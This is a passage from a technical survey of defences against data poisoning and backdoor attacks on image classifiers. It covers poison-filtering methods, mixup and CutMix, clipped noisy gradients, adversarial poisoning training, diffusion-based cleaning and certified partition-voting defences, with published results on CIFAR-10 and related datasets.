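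Unlike the other filters, SAGE's can be used only after the owner has confirmed two poison images from the base class and two clean images from every class. A network trained on CIFAR-100 compares each remaining image with these 22 examples, and the filter removes those more similar to the poison ones. The closest test to a visible blend was a clean-label backdoor with a blended trigger. SAGE cut that attack's success rate from 94% to 46%, its weakest result against four backdoors.

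Smutny (2025), *Dirty and Clean-Label attack detection using GAN discriminators*, trained a network to recognise genuine images of a single class. The network detected all the tested poison once the changes to the images reached 0.20. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, that equals 51 on the 0-to-255 scale, far above the limits of 8 and 16 used in most recent attacks.

A high detection rate doesn't guarantee safety. *TraceGuard* (2026), which filters training data for models that combine images and text, cut attack success to 10% or less in 17 of 19 tests. But it notes that the few poison images a filter misses can be enough to sustain an attack.

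### Searching for copies of a known target

EPIC and SAGE both assume that the owner doesn't know the target, but sometimes the owner can guess it. For example, a company with a face-recognition gate might have a list of the photographs it most needs to classify correctly, and an auditor could search the training set for faint copies of those photographs.

Blending makes this search fairly simple, because the copy has to line up with the target to work well. The auditor can shrink every picture to the network's input size, keep only the fine detail (the differences between neighbouring pixels), and compute the correlation with each photograph on the list. If the base image and the target have equal contrast and unrelated detail, the expected correlation is

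γ / √(γ² + (1 − γ)²)

The correlation between a blended image and its overlay is about 0.39 at 30% opacity, 0.11 at 10% and 0.03 at 3%. For unrelated CIFAR-10 images, the correlation would typically differ from zero by about 0.02 if all 3,072 values in each image were independent, and by more in practice because neighbouring values are related. A 30% overlay should therefore stand out, while a 3% overlay would be hard to distinguish among thousands of ordinary images. Shrinking the images before comparing them also exposes overlays that appear only after resizing, like those of Quiring and Rieck.

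No published experiment appears to have tried this search on blended targets. It would fail if the attacker used a photograph the auditor doesn't have, since another picture of the same person wouldn't line up with the overlay. Attacks without an overlay leave no copy to find, although the auditor could still look for images that are close to the target in feature space and have the wrong label.

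### Undetectability, robustness and attackers who adapt

An attacker can add more poison to make its effect harder to remove, but this may also make the poison easier to detect. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) measured this trade-off for backdoors, scoring detection from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). On CIFAR-10, five mislabelled images with a trigger gave a 69% attack success rate and a detection score of 0.56. Twenty images raised these to 99% and 0.80.

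They then repaired the poisoned networks with a small set of trusted images. The repair lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point in a network poisoned with 10 images, and by nearly 2 points in one poisoned with 2,000. None of the data poisoning attacks they tested was both hard to detect and hard to repair.

Their detector examines the finished network and tries to reconstruct a trigger, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a blended target, which has no trigger. More or stronger blends would give an auditor who has the target more to find. But adding poison images can make the Deep k-NN filter less effective. At k = 8, Aghakhani and colleagues found that it nearly stopped an attack with five poison images, but an attack with ten still succeeded 31% of the time.

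An attacker who knows about Deep k-NN can exploit it by adding extra poison images close to the existing ones, so that they count as one another's neighbours. Yang and colleagues say that an attack would have to produce clusters of effective poison images to get past EPIC, which they expect to be demanding. *SAGE* notes that its own filter could miss poison images that differ too much from the confirmed ones. Neither paper tested the kind of attack it describes. Making poison images more alike might help them get past EPIC but would make them easier for SAGE to find, so the two filters together could be harder to evade.

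## Defences that change training or limit the influence of each image

An owner who can't find the poison images can still train in a way that reduces their influence. This changes how the network learns from every image, which usually lowers accuracy or increases computing time.

### Mixing images and their labels

Mixup is a training technique that researchers developed to improve accuracy on new images. It blends random pairs of training images and divides their labels in the same proportion:

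mixed image = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

mixed label = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the images, y₁ and y₂ are their labels, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. An image made from 70% dog and 30% bird gets the label "70% dog, 30% bird", and the loss is lowest when the network outputs those probabilities.

By this standard, a blended poison image has the wrong label, because it is 30% bird but labelled "100% dog". Mixup therefore trains the network on many images whose labels contradict the poison's. With ten equal classes, 2% of random pairs consist of a bird and a dog, which is about 1,000 of the 50,000 mixed images in a CIFAR-10 epoch. If every value of λ is equally likely, about 200 of those are between 20% and 40% bird, four times as many as the attacker's 50 poison images. Mixup also dilutes the poison. Mixing a poison image equally with a truck image reduces the bird's share from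 30% to 15%.

The attack could still work. Mixup trains the network to count faint birds in general towards "bird", but the poisoned images all contain the same bird in the same position, and a large network might learn that bird as an exception.

*Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) tested mixup and three related techniques as defences against gradient matching. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and divides the label by area. Cutout blanks out a rectangle. MaxUp makes several altered copies of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. The tests used a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned at a pixel bound of 16. In the "prepared" column, the attacker made the poison on a network trained with the same defence.

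| Training method | Success, unprepared attacker | Success, prepared attacker | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Mixup, two images | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |
| Noisy gradients, weak | 77% | 86% | 91.3% |
| Noisy gradients, strong | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |

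Ordinary mixup halved the success of an unprepared attacker and lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. Against a prepared attacker, the fall in success from 90% to 72% could be chance, since the study describes each figure as an average of 20 runs. Rates such as 72% and 1% can't come from exactly 20 runs, so some settings must have had a different number. Despite the paper's title, the techniques that worked best did reduce accuracy, with MaxUp lowering it by six points.

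Borgnia and colleagues suggest that mixup protects less well than CutMix against a prepared attacker because mixup keeps the attacker's whole change in the mixed image, whereas CutMix removes an unpredictable part of it. Mixup also keeps the whole of a blended overlay, but makes it fainter.

Borgnia and colleagues also tested a backdoor that put a 4×4 patch on every image of one class. CutMix reduced its success rate from 100% to 36%, but mixup left it at 100%. A follow-up, *DP-InstaHide* (2021), reports a fall from 98.3% to 14.1% with CutMix in its most aggressive setting. These results are weak evidence about overlays. CutMix can cut a small patch out of a picture, but any rectangle from a blended image still contains part of the target photograph, and CutMix pastes it in the same position, so it still lines up with the target. Borgnia and colleagues did not test any of these techniques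 on blended poison.

### Clipped and noisy gradients

Another approach limits how far any single image can move the weights. The training program computes a separate gradient g for each image and shortens it if it is longer than a chosen limit M:

clipped gradient = g × min(1, M / ‖g‖)

DP-SGD clips the gradients, averages them, adds random noise and updates the weights. It comes from privacy research, which aims to keep a model from revealing whether a particular record was in its training data.

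Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, examined why gradient shaping might stop poisoning. They used FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and blended coats into 100 pictures of dresses, which kept the label "dress". When they retrained a small network with these blends, their gradients were larger than those of clean images and pointed in roughly the opposite direction. Both differences grew with the opacity of the coats.

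This is one of the few measurements of blended images in research on defences, but the set-up differs from a targeted attack. Each dress image had a different coat blended into it, so the blends trained the network to confuse the two classes, and at the highest opacities the label was plainly wrong. A faint blend that the network already classifies correctly has a small gradient, which clipping leaves unchanged.

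They also tested the attack of Shafahi and colleagues, counting it as a success if the network misclassified the target at any epoch of the retraining. DP-SGD kept the target's label from changing when the attack used a single poison image. The version with several poison images, which normally includes the overlay, needed more of them under DP-SGD.

Clipping and noise are less effective against an attacker who expects them. In tests by Borgnia and colleagues, strong noise cut the success rate of gradient matching to 1%, but an attacker who prepared for the noise brought it back up to 40%. The network lost more than ten points of accuracy in both cases. DP-SGD can also provide a formal guarantee against poisoning, but on CIFAR-10 that guarantee covers only attacks that alter a single training image.

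### Training against simulated poison

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, poison the network's own training batches, so that it learns to classify images correctly in spite of poison. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Split each batch at random into images to poison and stand-in targets. In the main tests, each image had a 75% chance of going into the first group.
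2. Take the most common label among the images to poison, and use it as the wrong label for the stand-in targets.
3. Alter the images to poison with five steps of gradient matching, so that training on them would push the stand-in targets towards the wrong label.
4. Train on both groups with their original, correct labels.

A real attacker might use 250 steps of gradient matching but has to guess what the network will look like, while the defender works on the network as it is.

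In 20 trials per attack on networks trained from scratch, this training cut the success rate from 90% to zero for gradient matching and from 69.5% to 10% for MetaPoison. It also cut the success rate of feature collision on a frozen network from 100% to zero, although the defence had simulated only gradient matching. Where possible, the attacker had prepared the poison on a network with the same defence. Zero successes in 20 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%.

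In the gradient matching test, the defence lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 88.3% and lengthened training from 16 minutes to over four hours. Whoever publishes a pretrained network can do some of the defensive training. When only the publisher used the defence and the victim trained a new final layer in the ordinary way, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 20% of trials. It succeeded in 10% when the victim also used the defence and in 100% when neither did.

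In a collision, where a poison image lies near the target, the defended network unexpectedly treats the poison image as a mislabelled picture from the target's own class. Its prediction for the poison image shifts towards the target's label, and the target stays in its own class rather than moving into the base class.

Geiping and colleagues describe their targeted attacks as small changes to every pixel. They report no result for a visible overlay, but they argue on theoretical grounds that training against simulated overlays is equivalent to mixup. The equivalence doesn't quite hold for the algorithm they describe, which leaves the base image's label unchanged, whereas mixup divides the label between the two classes. Training on simulated overlays would teach the network to classify a dog with a faint bird as a dog and a bird at full strength as a bird. The blended attack relies on the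 network failing to learn this distinction. Mixup instead teaches it to treat a faint bird as slight evidence for "bird". Both methods should weaken the attack, and they would be easy to compare directly because simulating plain overlays needs no optimisation.

### Cleaning the images with a diffusion model

In *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) clean the images before training and leave the training program unchanged. They add random noise of strength σ to every training image, then reconstruct the image with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones. The noise drowns out the attacker's small changes, and the diffusion model is not trained to restore them. This requires only one pass over the data with a ready-made model.

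Each attack poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 images at a pixel bound of 16 and was run 100 times. On pretrained networks, the weakest cleaning (σ = 0.1) cut the success rate from 68.8% to zero for feature collision and from 100% to zero for Bullseye Polytope, while accuracy fell by only about 0.3 points.

Cleaning cost more when the network trained from scratch. This table compares it with other defences in the same tests:

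| Defence | Gradient matching: success | Gradient matching: accuracy | Bullseye Polytope: success | Bullseye Polytope: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 92.3% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Clipped, noisy gradients | 4% | 76.0% | 7% | 93.9% |
| Adversarial training | 2% | 66.5% | 96% | 90.3% |
| Friendly noise | 8% | 87.6% | 10% | 90.2% |
| Run-off vote of 250 networks | 10% | 70.2% | not tested | not tested |
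| Diffusion cleaning, σ = 0.1 | 9% | 86.5% | 0% | 93.5% |

The friendly noise defence adds weak random noise to the training images, along with noise that the owner has computed in advance to do little harm to accuracy. Hong and colleagues say their own defence reduces attack success the most, but friendly noise did about as well against gradient matching.

Some of these figures conflict with the frozen-network tests by Geiping and colleagues. In those tests, Bullseye Polytope still succeeded 85% of the time against training with noisy gradients, and accuracy fell to 69.8%. Adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate to 5%. It used a bound of 8 instead of 4, which may explain why the adversarial training results differ. The conflict over noisy gradients is harder to explain. Clipping each image's gradient separately is normally slow, but their runs took no longer than ordinary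 training. They may have clipped only the average gradient of each batch, which would have left individual poison images with much more influence.

Stronger cleaning stops more attacks but blurs more of the useful detail. At σ = 0.25, gradient matching succeeded in 3% of trials, but accuracy fell to 71.9%. Starting from a network pretrained on a large outside dataset raised accuracy to 79.0%, with no successful attacks. The weakest cleaning (σ = 0.1) failed in some settings. Gradient matching succeeded 54% of the time when the attacker's limit applied to the total change in an image instead of to each pixel. On TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope succeeded every time, and cleaning at σ = 0.25 was needed to reduce its success rate to 10–15%.

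A blended overlay could be harder to remove than these optimised changes, but Hong and colleagues report no test of one. By their formula, noise of σ = 0.1 is about 13 on the 0–255 scale. A 30% blend that changes every value by 18 is only slightly stronger than the noise at any one pixel. But the overlay shifts whole areas in the same direction, while the noise averages out to about 1.3 over 100 neighbouring pixels, so the bird's shape is still clear enough for the diffusion model to reconstruct. The model might keep the bird as part of the picture, or it might remove some of the bird because double exposures are rare in ordinary photographs.

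The method also provides a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that limited poisoning can't change the predicted label of a given image. To compute it, the owner trains many networks, each on a copy of the data that has been noised and cleaned differently. If a share p of the networks agree on a label, poisoning with a total size below σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can't change the majority label. Φ⁻¹ converts the share into a number of standard deviations, about 3.1 for 99.9%. Because p is estimated, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

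That guarantee is far too small for overlays. With σ = 0.25 and 99.9% agreement, it covers a total change of about 0.8. On the same scale, the blend in the example above measures 3.9, and 50 of them total nearly 200. Computing the certificates also required 10,000 networks, at 15 seconds each. Hong and colleagues point out that cleaning stops existing attacks at sizes where they can't certify anything. They conclude that either the attacks are weaker than they could be or the certificate is too cautious.

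### Voting between separately trained networks

A different kind of certificate counts poison images and ignores how much each one has changed. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain it in three steps:

1. Split the training set into k parts by a fixed rule that looks only at the image itself. They add up all its pixel values, divide the sum by k and use the remainder as the number of the part.
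2. Train one network on each part, with no contact between them.
3. Classify a new picture with all k networks, and give it the label with the most votes.

Each added image goes into only one part of the training set, so it can affect only one network and change only one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winning label to the runner-up, which narrows the margin by two votes. The winning label therefore stays the same as long as the number of added images is less than about half the margin.

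Suppose the owner uses 250 parts, and a photograph of a bird gets 150 votes for "bird", 60 for "dog" and 40 for other labels. The margin is 90, so the label is guaranteed not to change if 44 or fewer images are added. With 45, "bird" and "dog" could tie at 105 votes each, and the label would stay "bird" only if the fixed class order used to break ties favours it. The original blended attack used 50 poison images, slightly more than this guarantee covers.

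An attacker who alters images already in the training set needs even fewer. Altering an image changes its pixel sum, which can move it to another part of the training set and affect two networks. Each alteration counts as two changes, so the same vote is certain to withstand only 22 alterations.

The guarantee holds whatever the poison looks like, whether it is a 30% overlay, an optimised change or a picture with the wrong label. It is therefore the only protection in this section that covers full-strength blended poison without relying on experimental results.

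It is also a worst case. An attacker who knows the partitioning rule could place 50 poison images in 50 different parts by slightly changing a pixel value in each. But each part would then contain one blended dog among about 200 images, and a single poison image failed in the original experiments when all layers were trainable. If the attacker needed five images to change one network's vote, 50 would change only ten votes. Levine and Feizi report certificates but no attacks, so the number of blended images an attacker would need is unknown.

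### How small parts weaken the vote

The bird in the example is an unusually easy picture, and the certificate for typical CIFAR-10 images is much smaller. The last column gives the number of changes that at least half of all test images can withstand and still be labelled correctly. Levine and Feizi took their traffic signs from a German dataset with 43 classes.

| Dataset | Parts | Average images per class in each part | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
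|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 100 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 20 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 5 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 18 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 9 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

With 250 parts, the guarantee for a typical CIFAR-10 test image covers up to five added training images or two altered ones. The vote was right only 55.7% of the time, while ordinary networks exceed 90% on the same dataset. Training the 250 networks took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor, and the owner has to run all of them on every new image.

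A strong guarantee needs many parts, because k parts can never tolerate more than k/2 changes. Withstanding 50 added images takes at least 100 parts, even if every network predicts the same class. But more parts leave fewer images in each one, which makes the networks less accurate.

This problem arises with fewer parts in datasets with many classes, since they usually have fewer images per class. Splitting TinyImageNet into 50 parts would leave ten images per class in each part, and splitting it into 250 would leave two. Splitting ImageNet into 250 parts would leave about five.

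Having more classes can also help, because it may scatter the wrong votes. If 250 networks are right 35% of the time, about 88 vote for the correct label and 162 vote for wrong ones. Spread evenly over nine wrong labels, the 162 votes give each label 18, and the margin is 70. Spread over 199 wrong labels, they give each less than one on average, and the margin rises to about 87. Real mistakes are less evenly spread, since networks confuse cats with dogs far more often than with trucks. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, with the training set split into 250 parts, the margin is only about ten.

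Accuracy also depends on how hard the images are to classify. With 18 images per class, a network trained on traffic signs was right 73.9% of the time, while one trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 per class was right 35.2% of the time, although it had far fewer labels to choose from. Traffic signs are standardised, so they vary less within a class than CIFAR-10 subjects such as birds.

Levine and Feizi also have a version with much better results. It learns features from all the images without their labels, then trains a small classifier on the labels in each part. With 250 parts, it was 90.3% accurate on CIFAR-10, and its prediction for a typical image was guaranteed to withstand 124 changed labels. But this guarantee assumes that nobody has altered the images, so it doesn't cover a blended attack. An owner who took the features from a trusted outside network could keep the original guarantee,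 because each poisoned image would still affect only one classifier. The accuracy would then depend on how well the outside features suit the task.

### Later certificates

Several later methods are designed to give a larger guarantee from the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each image to train several networks instead of one. A poison image then affects a fixed group of networks, some of which may already vote for the wrong label, so the attacker can't target only correct votes. This method requires training more networks.

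In 2023, Rezaei and colleagues proposed a run-off election, in which every network chooses between the two labels that led the first round. Networks that first voted for other labels then count too, which can widen the margin. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin used this method with 250 networks in their comparison. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that bagging, which trains each network on a random sample of the data, gives guarantees that hold only with high probability. The paper also notes that voting protects against backdoors as well, provided the trigger wouldn't fool networks trained on clean data.

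A voting certificate applies to a single photograph, whereas an attack success rate is averaged over many. This matters because some targets are much easier to attack than others, as *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* confirmed in 2025. A defence that works on 20 random targets could still fail on the one the attacker cares about. The owner can check the margin of the vote whenever the classifier is in use, even if the training set already contains poison. If the margin is 90, the label is the one that clean data would have produced, unless the attacker made more than about 45 changes. A face-recognition gate could send anyone with a narrow margin to a guard.

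Such guarantees may only be able to improve so far. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least n clean images to classify a given picture correctly, a training set of N images can tolerate only N/n poison images, up to a constant factor. If the conjecture is true, partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its networks learn from as few images as possible. The owner would then gain most from networks that need fewer examples, and a task with many similar classes would remain hard to protect because it takes many examples to learn.
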